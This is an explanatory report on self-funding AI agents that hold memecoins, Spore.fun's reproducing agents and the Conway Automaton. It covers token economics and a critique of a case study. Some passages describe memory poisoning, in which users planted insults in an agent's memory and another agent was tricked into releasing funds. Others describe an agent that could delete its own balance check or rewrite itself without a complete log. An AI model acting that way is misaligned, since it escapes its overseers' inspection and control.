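People send tokens to a well-known agent partly because its posts can raise the tokens' price. Blockworks reported that hundreds of people had been promoting their own tokens to Truth Terminal for months. Someone who creates a billion tokens at almost no cost can give the agent ten million and keep the rest. If the agent mentions the token and people buy it, the sender's remaining tokens rise in value. The gift works like a payment for advertising, except that the agent has promised nothing and the tokens it receives may be worthless.

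Fartcoin reached the wallet this way. Fortune reported in December 2024 that the idea for the token came from a chatbot and that an unidentified person launched it on Pump.fun. A later Blockworks article, *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, reported that the bot already had more money in another memecoin than in GOAT, which had made it famous.

By January 2025 the wallets held more than 500 kinds of token worth $43 million in total, according to Vasileva. She valued one gift, of a token called BORI, at over $25 million. She added that Truth Terminal could not readily sell most of the tokens without ruining the projects behind them. Andreessen's gift of bitcoin was much smaller but more useful, because so many people trade bitcoin that a sale of $50,000 hardly affects its price.

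### Selling the agent's own tokens

An agent may also have tokens because it or its maker issued them and kept some, as on Spore.fun. Either way, it has to find buyers for them before it can pay a bill in dollars. If it sells through a liquidity pool, the amount it receives depends on the pool's size as well as the price.

Suppose a pool holds 50 million tokens and $50,000, so the latest price is a tenth of a cent. The agent holds 100 million tokens, nominally worth $100,000. This is already twice as much money as the pool contains. With no fees and the product of the two reserves held constant, a sale of the whole holding works out as follows:

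1. Before the sale, the product of the reserves is 50 million × 50,000, or 2.5 trillion.
2. The agent adds its 100 million tokens, so the pool now holds 150 million.
3. To keep the product at 2.5 trillion, the pool must hold 2.5 trillion ÷ 150 million, or about $16,700.
4. The agent receives the difference between $50,000 and $16,700, about $33,300.
5. The new price is $16,700 ÷ 150 million, or about 0.011 cents, which is 89 per cent lower than before.

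In general, if the pool holds T tokens and D dollars and the agent sells a tokens, then:

proceeds = D × a ÷ (T + a)

The fraction is always less than one, so the agent can never take out all the dollars, however many tokens it has.

Selling in smaller portions doesn't help if nobody else trades in between. The first 50 million tokens would bring $25,000 and the second 50 million only $8,300, for the same total. Waiting helps only if new buyers put dollars into the pool in the meantime. If the pool held ten times as much of both tokens and dollars, the latest price would be the same, but the agent would receive about $83,300 and the price would fall by 31 per cent. So two agents with holdings of the same nominal value can have very different amounts to spend.

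A seller can avoid the pool by finding a private buyer. Ayrey and the finance committee did this with part of the Fartcoin holding on 21 January 2025, when they accepted an anonymous offer. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Vasileva reported that 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet. They were worth about $22 million at the market price two days later, $1.45, but a buyer who accepts limits on reselling would normally expect a discount. ChainCatcher's report of the deal doesn't include the sale price. The wallet kept about 5.1 million Fartcoin, worth $7.4 million at the same market price.

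Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, which Truth Terminal was to hold for the long term, so some of the money again depended on the price of a memecoin. Vasileva put the bot's holding at around 0.5 per cent of the supply, or five million tokens. Coinlive reported a price of about $0.36 after the foundation's announcement, which made those tokens nominally worth $1.8 million. If the foundation kept them all, their nominal value was about $71,000 in August 2026.

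### A share of trading fees

An agent can also earn money from a token without selling any it holds. The market's operator charges a small percentage fee on each trade and sends part of it to the agent. Both buyers and sellers pay the fee, so the agent can earn money even when the price is falling.

Donald Trump's memecoin, though unrelated to AI agents, shows how a fall in a token's price affects holdings and fee income differently. In July 2026 it was trading at $1.68, 97 per cent below its high, but Trump still earned fees each time someone bought or sold it, according to Fortune (2026). Companies affiliated with the Trump Organization also owned about 80 per cent of the supply. The fall in price directly reduced the nominal value of that holding, but it reduces fee income only if people trade fewer dollars' worth of the token.

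If a token had a 1 per cent trading fee, split equally between the agent and the launch platform, $100,000 of trading in a day would earn the agent $500. Inference for an agent on an inexpensive model reportedly costs about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day, which $4,800 of daily trading would cover. Fees arrive in small amounts, and if traders pay them in a stablecoin or another widely traded currency, the agent can spend them without pushing down the price of its own token.

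Luna, an agent on Virtuals Protocol, is an example of this model from late 2024. Endorsements by Luna and Truth Terminal had helped set off that October's surge of interest in AI memecoins, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024). Truth Terminal gained from a post about GOAT only if the price rose and someone later sold from its wallet, whereas an agent with a share of the fees gains whenever a post about its token makes people trade, even if they sell.

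The amount such an agent can spend depends on how the trading fee is divided. The platform, the person who launched the agent and the agent itself may each receive a share, so Luna's income can't be calculated from its token's trading volume alone. If the agent's share goes to an address whose key the creator holds, it is the creator's income, and the creator may not spend it on servers. A liquidity pool also collects no fee on trades made on ordinary exchanges.

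Trading volume can fall as far as a price does. CoinMarketCap showed $125 million of GOAT trading over 24 hours around the end of 2024, and CoinGecko showed $1.3 million in August 2026. If GOAT had carried a 1 per cent fee on every trade, daily fees would have dropped from $1.25 million to about $13,000.

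## Spore.fun: agents that had to raise money to survive and reproduce

In December 2024, eleven weeks after GOAT appeared, Marvin Tong launched Spore.fun, a platform on which every agent would begin by issuing its own memecoin. Truth Terminal's tokens had been gifts, and nobody had planned for them to cover its running costs, but each Spore.fun agent was meant to use its treasury to rent a server with an enclave from Phala Network, which Tong had founded. An agent could start successors if its token did well and would shut down if the token did badly.

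The agents ran on Eliza (also called ElizaOS), free software for building agents with a memory, a wallet and an account on X. A profile in ChainCatcher traces Spore.fun to a meeting between Tong and Eliza's creator, Shaw, where Tong argued that an agent inside an enclave could be fully autonomous. Developers from Phala began contributing to Eliza, and Tong launched Spore.fun soon afterwards.

In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Tong (2024) argued that AI designed by people will always have human limits, so AI should create AI. He hoped for millions of agents and eventually artificial general intelligence. He warned readers that the game would not make them rich and that they should not invest lightly.

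The scheme had ten rules, which Tong called commandments. Under these rules, only AI may create AI, and it must create its own wealth. Successful agents may reproduce, unsuccessful ones destroy themselves, and children inherit their parents' traits with random mutations. The first rule could not apply to the original agent, because the developers had to make it.

### The life cycle

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, a case study of the project, date the launch to 25 December 2024 and the first token to the next day. Their description and the token shares that the pseudonymous crypto writer 0xjs listed give the following plan for an agent's life:

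1. The agent starts up in an enclave on Phala's network, where it generates its wallet key and its login details for X.
2. It creates a token on Pump.fun and buys 10.1 per cent of the supply. It keeps 10 per cent and sends 0.1 per cent to ai16z, another crypto project by Eliza's creator.
3. It posts on X to attract buyers and pays for its computing from its treasury.
4. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the token gets a liquidity pool on Raydium, an exchange on Solana. The agent sells some of its own tokens for 10 SOL (SOL is Solana's currency) and uses the money to start the next generation.
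5. Each child creates a token in the same way but buys 15.1 per cent of it. It keeps 10 per cent, gives 5 per cent to its parent and sends 0.1 per cent to ai16z.
6. If the token does not reach $500,000 in time, the agent shuts down and its remaining money goes into a common fund. Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example of the time limit.

According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), a successful agent was to have two children. The parent received a stake in each child as tokens, nominally worth $25,000 if the child's token reached $500,000. This resembles the profit share in StorJ, except that StorJ's children would have paid their parents from customers' payments.

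The Delft students' TENNET was supposed to copy itself once it had saved enough for another server. A Spore agent instead needed a high token price, which it could reach with much less money than the $500,000 valuation suggests. Pump.fun sells new tokens along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase. In a hypothetical example, a token has a supply of one billion, and its curve works like a liquidity pool that starts with all the tokens and $5,000. If there are no fees and the product of the two reserves stays constant, buyers have to pay in only $45,000 before the latest price implies a valuation of $500,000.

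At that point the pool holds 100 million tokens and $50,000. If the agent sells its own 100 million tokens to pay for servers, it receives $25,000 and the valuation drops to $125,000. An agent that has not yet reached the mark would therefore do best to sell as few tokens as possible, even though this is when it most needs money. The rule as Hu and Rong describe it required the token to reach a $500,000 valuation but not to stay there, so a brief surge of buying could be enough.

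### What the children inherited

Each agent had a "genome", a file of settings. Hu and Rong's examples include how often the agent posts, how it words its prompts and how it manages liquidity. When an agent reproduced, the program was supposed to copy the file, change some settings at random and start the child with the altered copy. If agents with a certain posting habit attracted more buyers, they would have more children, and the habit would spread.

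All the agents used the same language model, so mutation could alter only the instructions and settings around it. For TENNET, the inherited trait was a preference among hosting companies, which directly affected how long a server survived. Posting frequency has a much less certain effect on a token's price, which also moves for many other reasons.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* describes votes in which holders of a parent agent's token choose the characteristics and purpose of its children. These votes are hard to reconcile with the rule that only AI may create AI. They also complicate the comparison with natural selection, since a child's success might come from a trait that people designed and voted for.

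To vote, holders staked their tokens, locking them up for a time. Phala warned that someone could stake a large amount just before a deadline, swing the result and withdraw the tokens immediately. Around March 2025, it announced a remedy developed with the company Mind Network. Voters would encrypt their choices, and software would add them up using fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it. An enclave would then decrypt only the total. The system would also hide the size of the stakes.

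Hiding the count makes it harder to work out how large a stake would change the result, but a rich holder can still stake more than everyone else. Locking tokens for some time after the vote would deal with quick withdrawals more directly. Phala explained the tactic in general terms and did not name a vote that anyone had manipulated.

### Hu and Rong's case study

Hu and Rong approached Spore.fun from artificial life, a field in which researchers build programs that copy themselves, vary and compete. Two well-known systems, Tierra and Avida, kept such programs in a closed world inside a computer. The programs evolved new tricks for a while, including living as parasites on other programs, but then little new appeared. Some researchers suspect that programs in a closed world with fixed rules eventually run out of things to adapt to. Spore.fun's agents received money and messages from outside,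 so Hu and Rong wanted to see whether these agents would keep changing.

The researchers collected the original agent's posts on X between January and April 2025. These comprised 946 original posts and 16,268 replies, or 17,214 in all, although the paper gives the total as 17,232. The researchers also collected records of token launches, prices and transactions from the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

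Almost 95 per cent of the posts were replies, so the agent mostly used X to talk to other accounts. The collection covers only the original agent and misses the first week, when the first children appeared. The paper depends more on blockchain records and the developers' recollections for what the descendants did and why.

### Thirteen births and one survivor

The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, which Hu and Rong count as generation 2. Generation 3 had six agents, generation 4 had four and generation 5 had one. These counts come from a family tree on a fan wiki. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead, and only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

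Hu and Rong write that the reproduction rule worked flawlessly whenever the program called it. That seems fair about the code, since the agents did create wallets and tokens for their children, but it doesn't mean that every birth followed the published plan. Adam and Eve had six children between them, when two each would have made four. The original agent was still well above the $500,000 mark in May, but the tree shows no children after its first two.

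The paper does not date the deaths or give a cause for each one. Some agents may have missed the $500,000 mark and shut down as planned, but Adam and Eve had passed it. 0xJeff (2024) reported in *2025 AI Agent New Trends* on 27 December that their tokens were each worth more than $1 million. The two agents may have run out of money later, or someone may have switched them off.

The survivor's wallet probably held less spendable money than its balance suggests. In the project's first days, 0xjs reported that the original token, SPORE, had a market value of $40 million and that the agent's own holdings were worth $4.3 million. The agent was supposed to keep 10 per cent of its token, which would account for $4 million of this. In May 2025, 10 per cent of SPORE would have been worth $110,000, nearly the whole balance. Hu and Rong don't list the wallet's contents, but the similar amounts suggest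 that it still held mostly SPORE. If so, dividing the balance by the rent would overstate how long the agent could pay for its hosting.

The early prices of Adam's and Eve's tokens are poor evidence that the agents had strong "DNA", the quality Tong attributed to agents that make money. One of the developers told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that money poured into the tokens almost as soon as they existed. Neither agent yet had a record of good decisions for buyers to respond to. Even 0xjs, who was hopeful about the idea, called the project mainly a hype token at that stage.

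### Snipers

Bots known as snipers watch a blockchain for new tokens and buy them before anyone else can. A Spore parent paid for its child's launch from a public wallet, so snipers could find the launch by monitoring that wallet. According to Hu and Rong, they bought the child's first tokens in the same block (a batch of transactions recorded together) as the launch, so ordinary buyers had no chance to buy first.

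The curve for the invented token from earlier starts with one billion tokens and $5,000. A sniper immediately spends $5,000 and gets 500 million tokens. An ordinary buyer then spends the same amount but gets only 167 million, because the price has risen. The valuation is now $45,000. The sniper sells everything for $9,000, a profit of $4,000, and the valuation falls to $7,200. The ordinary buyer's tokens would now sell for $1,000, a loss of $4,000, which is the sniper's entire profit.

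Sniping also harms the child. If the sniper buys first, the child has to pay more for its own share, and after the sniper sells, the child's token is much further from $500,000. People who lose money this way are also less likely to buy the next child's token.

The developers responded with a second version of the launch program, which spread the parent's money over seven possible tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers could not know in advance which token would become the child. Those who chose wrongly presumably owned a token the agent had abandoned, and users complained of a "pre-announced rug". In a rug pull, the people behind a token abandon it and leave the buyers with nothing.

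The third version created a candidate token and monitored the early purchases. If the buying looked too suspicious, the program dropped that token and created another. It published a token's address only once the buying pattern resembled ordinary demand. This was fairer because people who waited for the announcement would not end up with a rejected token. A sniper might still evade this check by buying slowly, in small amounts, from several wallets.

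When Hu and Rong write that the snipers wiped out "Generation 1", they most likely mean the first launch method and the tokens created with it, since they go on to describe a "Generation 2 patch" and a "Generation 3 solution", which are both launch methods. The phrase doesn't fit either numbering of the agents. In Hu and Rong's family tree, generation 1 is the original agent, the only one that survived. 0xJeff calls Adam and Eve the first generation, but both lived long enough to reproduce.

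ChainCatcher's *Phala Network founder* (2024) supports this reading. It reported on 31 December that Tong was introducing a "fourth-generation token issuance model" for Eve, whose children belonged to the family's third generation. If Tong was counting launch methods, the developers had already used three within a week of the launch. The count of 13 births would also exclude any tokens that failed at launch or that the program rejected.

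Hu and Rong compare the contest to the arms races between hosts and parasites in Tierra. The defences in Tierra came from random changes in the programs, whereas on Spore.fun the developers noticed the attacks and rewrote the code. Hu and Rong call the new launch methods both an evolutionary adaptation and developer interventions. The second description is more accurate, since there is no sign that any agent developed a defence through mutation.

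### A launch without a race

Eve's new model drew on aiPool, another project that ran on Phala's enclaves. In this type of sale, as 0xJeff describes it, investors send money to an agent, and a program inside the enclave calculates each person's share and distributes the tokens.

For Eve's line, ChainCatcher reported that 65 per cent of each new token's supply would go to people on an approved list, in proportion to what they had paid in. Someone who supplied a tenth of the money would get 6.5 per cent of the tokens whether they paid first or last, so a faster bot would gain nothing in the initial sale. According to Hu and Rong, the rules also capped each person's contribution, but somebody still had to decide who was on the list.

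Another 20 per cent would go into a liquidity pool together with SPORE. The plan was to destroy the receipts that let depositors withdraw their tokens, so that nobody could empty the pool. The new agent would keep 10 per cent for its running costs and send 5 per cent to its parent.

Pairing the child's token with SPORE helped the original agent, because anyone who wanted to buy from the pool needed SPORE, but it made the child's finances more fragile. A child that sold its tokens there would receive SPORE, not dollars, and would have to sell the SPORE to pay a bill in another currency. If the price of SPORE fell, the child could afford less computing even if its own token had kept its value relative to SPORE.

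### Insults in the memory

An Eliza agent saves messages and uses them when it writes later posts. The developers told Hu and Rong that every mention, reply and quotation of an agent's posts went into its memory in the enclave. This was supposed to help the agents develop, but it also let anyone with an X account add to an agent's memory. Some users repeated an insulting phrase until the agent began to use it.

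This attack is called memory poisoning. The enclave cannot prevent it, because the trolls sent ordinary messages and the program saved them as it was meant to.

A repeated insult does little damage by itself, but the risk is greater if an agent uses the same memory to make decisions about money or its children. 0xJeff pointed to a game in which people had tricked another agent, Freysa, into releasing funds. Hu and Rong do not report anyone doing this to a Spore agent, but they warn that false memories could influence an agent's decisions as well as its posts.

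### Why Adam and Eve disagreed

The agents Adam and Eve had identical settings but reacted differently when a developer proposed giving their children "community DNA", or traits suggested by people. Adam posted that it wanted no features for human interaction in its lineage, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong found this split the most revealing surprise.

Tong turned the two answers into separate rules, which he called "Adam left, Eve right". Adam's descendants would launch on Pump.fun without protection against snipers, under conditions he described as "fast, brutal, merciless". Most would probably die, but a few might do extremely well. Eve's descendants would use the aiPool model and accept people's proposals.

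According to Hu and Rong, the agents diverged because their different experiences on X gave them different memories. They write that the clones became founders of separate economic systems in two weeks. But it must have taken less than a week, because the project launched on 25 December and ChainCatcher reported Eve's new model on the 31st.

Different memories are a plausible cause, since an Eliza agent's earlier conversations affect what it writes next. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can answer the same question differently. The names may also have mattered, because a model's training text includes a lot about Adam and Eve. One answer from each agent isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. To test the role of memory, an experimenter could ask many copies of both agents the question, then swap the two agents' memories and ask again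 to see whether the answers also swapped.

The program was supposed to introduce random mutations at each birth, yet the first two children had identical settings. Hu and Rong do not compare the settings of later agents or say how many of the 11 came from each line. Both lines had died out by May 2025, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether Adam's rules or Eve's worked better.

Thirteen births were too few to settle whether an open system keeps producing new forms of life. The agents behaved in some ways the developers had not expected, but their lineages were short, and most of the lasting changes came from the developers or from attackers. Hu and Rong present the project as both a pioneering effort and a cautionary tale.

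### Did the agents pay their rent?

Published descriptions of Spore.fun generally treat the agents' rent payments as fact. Tong wrote that the agents use their money to rent servers from Phala, and 0xjs wrote that this made the system completely self-sufficient. Hu and Rong likewise write in their introduction to the project that rental fees come directly from each agent's treasury, but in their results they write only that each treasury "is designed to fund" the computing.

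They still conclude that self-funding worked as intended. They may have seen payments in the blockchain data, but the paper lists none and gives no figure for the rent. The original Spore agent's survival doesn't prove that self-funding worked, because Phala could have kept its server running for free. They also accept too readily that an earlier agent, Truth Terminal, issued GOAT.

If the original agent paid its hosting fees on the blockchain, Solana's records should show regular transfers from its wallet to Phala. They should also show the agent first exchanging SPORE for a more widely accepted currency, unless Phala took payment in SPORE. None of the published descriptions identifies such a transfer.

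Even a complete set of receipts would be imperfect evidence that the agents could support themselves. Phala's founder created the project, and the agents were a good advertisement for Phala's enclaves, so the company had a reason to keep them running whether or not they paid. Regular payments to an unconnected company would be stronger evidence.

According to Hu and Rong, the language model also ran on Phala's network, so the agents depended on one supplier for both hosting and inference. This made the system simpler to build, but an agent that lost access to Phala would have lost both its server and its model.

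### What the developers could control

Phala advertised Spore.fun as evolution without human intervention. ChainCatcher's *The application of TEE in AI agents* (2024) made a narrower claim, that people could not access the agents' money because the keys were in an enclave.

Checking the claim about the wallets would require an attestation and the source code, as with tee_hee_he. According to 0xjs, Eliza's enclave software could produce attestations, but it could also run in a development simulator without the same protection. The attestation would therefore have to come from real hardware.

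The check would also need repeating after every update. The developers replaced the launch program at least twice, and Tong gave Adam's and Eve's descendants different rules. If a new version of the code had access to an existing wallet, whoever wrote it could in principle have added an instruction to spend the money, even with the key inside an enclave. Hu and Rong do not describe how updates reached the enclaves or who had to approve them. Nothing suggests that the developers took any funds.

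The developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent at any time. A Spore agent was therefore not independent by the usual test of who can stop it, even if nobody else could sign transactions from its wallet. X could also suspend an agent's account, which would cut it off from its main source of buyers.

Hu and Rong acknowledge this difficulty. They think later generations would not have survived without the developers' protection against snipers, but also that each repair made the experiment less natural. They ask whether the agents were living in the wild or in a heavily managed terrarium. The terrarium description better fits the launches and the rules of inheritance, but the buyers, trolls and snipers were real, and the developers could not control them.

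### The agent and its token in late 2026

The original agent stopped posting on X in January 2026, according to Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price*. It had outlived all its descendants by at least seven months. The page doesn't explain why the agent stopped posting. It may have run out of money, Phala may have switched it off, or it may have lost its account while its program kept running.

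SPORE still exists because a token needs no server of its own. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* gives its highest price as about 8 cents on 1 January 2025, which valued the supply of one billion at $81 million. On 27 November 2026 the supply was worth about $61,600, down 99.9 per cent from that peak. That was roughly an eighth of what an agent once needed to reproduce. The token had reached its lowest price six days earlier. About 18,500 accounts held it, but they had traded less than seven cents' worth in the previous 24 hours.

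If the agent still has a tenth of the supply, its holding is nominally worth about $6,000. Solana Compass reports $15,719 of liquidity. If that is all in one pool with the usual pricing rule, selling the whole holding at once would bring about $3,400 if the figure includes both sides of the pool, or $4,300 if it includes only one. If the program has stopped and nobody can restore its key, nobody can sell those tokens.

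The *Spore* entry in The Grid's registry of crypto projects lists the platform as active, but that does not establish that the website still works or that any agent is running.

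## The Conway Automaton: agents that stop when they cannot pay

In February 2026, a month after the original Spore agent stopped posting on X, the developer Sigil Wen announced an agent that was supposed to fund itself by selling its work instead of a token. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Wen said he had built the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. The agent program is called the Automaton, and it buys computing from a service called Conway Cloud. The names refer to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die under a few simple rules.

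Wen argued that language models were already capable enough to run a business but lacked permission to. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said a person still has to hand over passwords, log in and approve payments before an AI can rent a server. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, saw a more practical attraction. People who left agents running all day on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, were getting large inference bills, and Wen proposed that the agent pay them itself. Christopher noted that the parts, including agent wallets and the x402 payment standard, already existed. Wen combined them in a program that has to earn enough to keep running.

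### How an agent starts and what it does each turn

According to the README in Conway Research's *Automaton* repository, a person downloads and starts the program, which then generates an Ethereum wallet. The program signs a message with the wallet's key and sends it to Conway, which returns a password for its services. The signature shows that the program controls the wallet, so Conway doesn't need a person's name or email address. The program then asks for a name, the creator's blockchain address and a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's first instructions.

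After that, the agent runs in the usual loop of model calls and actions, with its identity, balance and history in every prompt. It has tools to run commands on a Linux server, put a service online, register a domain name or send a blockchain transaction. Between turns, a smaller program called the heartbeat checks the balance and the agent's health on a schedule, so the agent can sleep without paying for inference.

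The agent can also change itself while running. It can install new tools, edit its own source code and rewrite SOUL.md, a file in which it describes who it is. The program logs every change, and the creator has the right to inspect the log. The agent cannot edit its "constitution", three laws that every child also receives. The first forbids harming people, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. The second requires it to earn its living through honest work, and the third forbids deception. Protecting the file keeps the wording intact, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the laws or recognise when they apply.

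### Four levels of activity

The agent pays Conway from a balance of prepaid credits, which it or its creator can buy with stablecoins. Conway Research defines four levels by the size of this balance:

- **Normal.** The agent uses one of the most capable models, and its heartbeat runs often.
- **Low compute.** It switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops tasks that are not essential.
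- **Critical.** It uses as little inference as possible and looks for any way to earn money.
- **Dead.** The balance is zero and the agent stops.

The README sums up the last level in the sentence "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

A hypothetical agent has $6 in credits and no income. Its server costs $1 a day and its inference costs $5 a day, so the balance would last one day. A cheaper model cuts inference to 50 cents a day. If the agent switches immediately, its $6 lasts four days. If it waits until only $1 is left, the money lasts a day and a half in total, with 20 hours on the original model and 16 on the cheaper one. Savings from changing models are limited because the server rent stays the same. A cheaper model may also be worse at finding paid work.

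Christopher wrote that the heartbeat monitors the wallet, but the levels depend on credits. An agent can spend the stablecoins in its wallet with any supplier that accepts them. Credits are a claim on Conway, so an agent that converts all its money into credits depends on a single seller.

### Who enforces the rule

Conway Research calls the rule "physics", not punishment. That description suits an agent on a rented server better than one on its creator's own computer, where some of the first agents ran. vladimirwashere (2026) explained in *Sandbox auto-provision*, a change proposed four days after Wen's announcement, that the agent ran everything on the user's machine if the user had a Conway password but had not set up a Conway server. The change would have made the program rent a server automatically.

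On a home computer, the owner pays for the electricity and can keep the machine running regardless of what the agent earns. The agent stops at zero because its program checks the balance. The owner could delete that check and connect the agent to another model service, since the software's licence allows anyone to modify it. An agent might also delete the check itself, because the README lists only the constitution and "core laws" as protected files. That would gain it little while it still depended on Conway for its model, since Conway could refuse unpaid calls.

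"Stops existing" also overstates what happens on a home computer, where the agent's files and wallet key remain on the disk and its owner can add money and start it again. Conway Research provides a command for the creator to fund an agent, with 5.00 as the example amount. An agent whose creator keeps funding it can therefore run indefinitely without a customer, although the README describes honest work as the only path to survival.

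The change vladimirwashere proposed also had a bug affecting the creator's right to inspect the agent. An automated review found that the program would create its log in one folder on the rented server, then try to save later entries in another folder that did not exist. The agent could have kept rewriting itself without a complete record. One of the project's maintainers asked for a fix before accepting the change.

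### What a parent gives its child

An agent that does well is supposed to reproduce, though Conway Research sets no threshold like Spore.fun's $500,000 valuation. The process has four steps:

1. The parent rents a new server on Conway Cloud.
2. It sends money to the child's wallet.
3. It writes the child's genesis prompt.
4. The child starts running and has to pay its own bills.

Parent and child can exchange messages afterwards, and the program keeps a record of the family tree.

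Spore.fun's program was supposed to alter a child's settings at random, whereas an Automaton parent can choose what to pass on. If it has earned more from checking spreadsheets than from writing articles, it can tell the child to check spreadsheets. This could be much faster than waiting for a random change that helps, but it works only if the parent correctly identifies why it succeeded. A parent that made money by chance may give its children advice that sounds confident but doesn't help them.

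The README does not mention the child sharing its income with the parent. In StorJ, a parent could shut down a child that stopped sharing its profits, and Spore's children gave 5 per cent of their tokens to their parents. An Automaton parent could write a similar demand into the genesis prompt, but the child controls its own wallet, and the README describes no way for the parent to collect the money.

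This makes reproduction expensive for the parent. A parent with $20 that loses $2 a day can last ten days. If it gives $8 to a child that loses money at the same rate, the parent has six days left and the child has four. Their combined running time is still ten days, but each is more likely to fail if an unexpected bill arrives. If the child instead makes a profit of $1 a day, it earns back the $8 in eight days but keeps the money, so the parent is still $8 poorer even though the lineage is better off. An agent whose only goal is to maximize its own balance should therefore have children only if it expects them to send money back or do useful work for it.

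### Income without a token, and a wallet without an enclave

An Automaton is supposed to find customers who pay for a service, and the README contains no instruction to issue a token. Spore agents, by contrast, had to attract buyers for a memecoin before they had done anything useful. In theory, the Automaton's approach is a large improvement, because satisfied customers may buy again.

According to TBPN Digest, Wen's examples of how agents make money included selling software subscriptions and trading on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Winnings there come from other traders who bet the wrong way, so they are hard to describe as payment for work, though they may be honest. An agent that trades badly can also lose its server money in one bet.

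Speculators also created a token, $CONWAY, which the design did not call for. An anonymous promotional post, *The $CONWAY Thesis*, urged readers to buy it, largely because of Wen's reputation. The post also warned holders not to pester Wen or "beg for fees to be claimed", which suggests that a share of the trading fees was waiting for him. As with GOAT and Truth Terminal, a token can carry a project's name without paying for any of its computing. Nothing in the post connects the token to the agents' wallets, and any fees Wen claimed would have been his own income unless he passed them on.

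The second difference from Spore.fun is that the README does not require or mention an enclave. The program generates its wallet key on the machine where it runs, so the machine's operator, either the creator or Conway, may be able to copy the key. Amiller raised this problem in 2012.

Each agent registers its wallet in a public directory on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, using a standard called ERC-8004. Conway Research says this makes the agent "cryptographically verifiable". Registration lets others check that a message came from the holder of a given key. Unlike an attestation, it can't show which program is using the key, or whether a program is using it at all. A person could register a wallet and answer customers by hand, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

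For the same reason, an Automaton parent cannot verify that its child's server is running the right code before sending it money. In the Bitcoin Wiki design, the parent checked an attestation first.

### Thousands of agents and a maxed-out credit card

In his interview on 19 February, two days after the announcement, Wen said thousands of agents were already running and constantly checking GitHub for new versions. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Neither TBPN Digest nor the README includes a log, list of wallets or blockchain count to support these statements. Christopher wrote the next day that Conway Cloud's ability to work at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified".

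Even if the statements are all true, they are weak evidence that the agents supported themselves. A program that checks GitHub for updates may never have had a customer, and one person can run many copies. Wen's essay had 5 million views, and SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* counted 4,524 stars on the repository about three months after its creation. These figures show that people were curious, but GitHub users can star a repository as a bookmark without running the program.

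The number of agents is also hard to estimate from how quickly the credits ran out. If $1,000 lasted ten minutes, customers were spending $6,000 an hour, enough to run 6,000 agents if each cost a dollar an hour. But if agents were renting servers by the month at $5 each, 200 orders would use up $1,000 immediately. Some of the customers may not have been Automatons. ChainCatcher reported that people could add Conway's tools to other agents, including the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, which usually work for a person who pays the bills.

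The credit cards cast the most doubt on the claim that the agents funded themselves. Wen may have been giving them free computing, and so funding them himself. Or the agents may have paid Conway in stablecoins while Wen used his cards to buy more capacity from his own suppliers, which would be an ordinary cash-flow problem for a growing business. Even then, the stablecoins could have been deposits from the agents' creators. The fast spending shows that agents were using computing, but not who had earned the money.

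Wen was deliberately vague about income. He said agents with a profitable strategy had no more reason to advertise it than human traders do. This is a fair reason to keep a strategy secret, but he could have published total income without revealing how any agent earned it. He also expected results to resemble those of start-ups, with most agents failing and a few doing very well. If so, a new user could not learn much about the likely return from a handful of success stories.

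Agents are supposed to register on Base, so a researcher could check much of this by listing the registered wallets and adding up the stablecoins each one received from anyone other than its creator or parent. The totals could still be wrong, because a creator can send money from a second address and look like a customer, and payments made with credits inside Conway's own accounts would not appear on the blockchain.

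### Fortune Cat's $7.61

Tiphis's post *Surviving as an AI Agent* is written as the first-person account of Fortune Cat, an agent that had been on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, or about nine and a half days, and had about $7.61 in credits left. According to the post, the agent wrote and published the text itself.

Fortune Cat had taken just over 160 turns, or one every hour and a half on average, so it must have spent most of its time asleep or waiting. It used MiniMax M2.5 by default and estimated the saving from switching from GPT-4 to smaller models at about 90 per cent. It went into low-compute mode when its balance fell below $1 and sent distress signals when it fell below ten cents.

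A section on ways of earning money "that actually work" lists articles that attract tips, paid online tools, research or automation for other people, and guides. The post gives no income for any of them. The balance of $7.61 doesn't show whether the agent earned anything, because Tiphis doesn't say how much the agent had at the start. It would have the same balance if it had started with $50, spent $42.39 and earned nothing, or if it had started with $10, spent the same amount and earned $40. The post ends with a wallet address for tips, which are closer to the donations that Plantoid collected than to payment for a service.

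Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped running by the time of the post. This is far more than Spore.fun's 13 births, but these children were temporary workers. The parent gave each one a task lasting no more than four hours and reassigned the task if the worker failed. Workers failed because of network problems and timeouts, or because the parent had given them too little money. A count of children is therefore a poor measure of reproduction. Ten agents as busy as Fortune Cat would start more than 3,700 workers in ten days, enough to account for "thousands of agents" even if none of the children could support itself.

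Other users had trouble getting an agent started. One reported that a new server vanished from Conway's dashboard and that the buttons for buying credits did not work. The same user lost access to $20 by sending it on the wrong blockchain, and had to find another way to fund the agent before it could take its first turn. The user ended up running it on a Mac. Such problems are common in new software but serious for an agent that is supposed to manage without a person.

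### Agents under similar pressure elsewhere

A separate platform with a similar rule, build or die, has been more open about its failures. Its page *The Graveyard* lists 66 stopped agents, most with a short farewell message. Of the first 20, six are marked as having exhausted their budgets and five as killed by their users. The other nine have no cause listed. They lasted between 5 and 950 cycles of activity.

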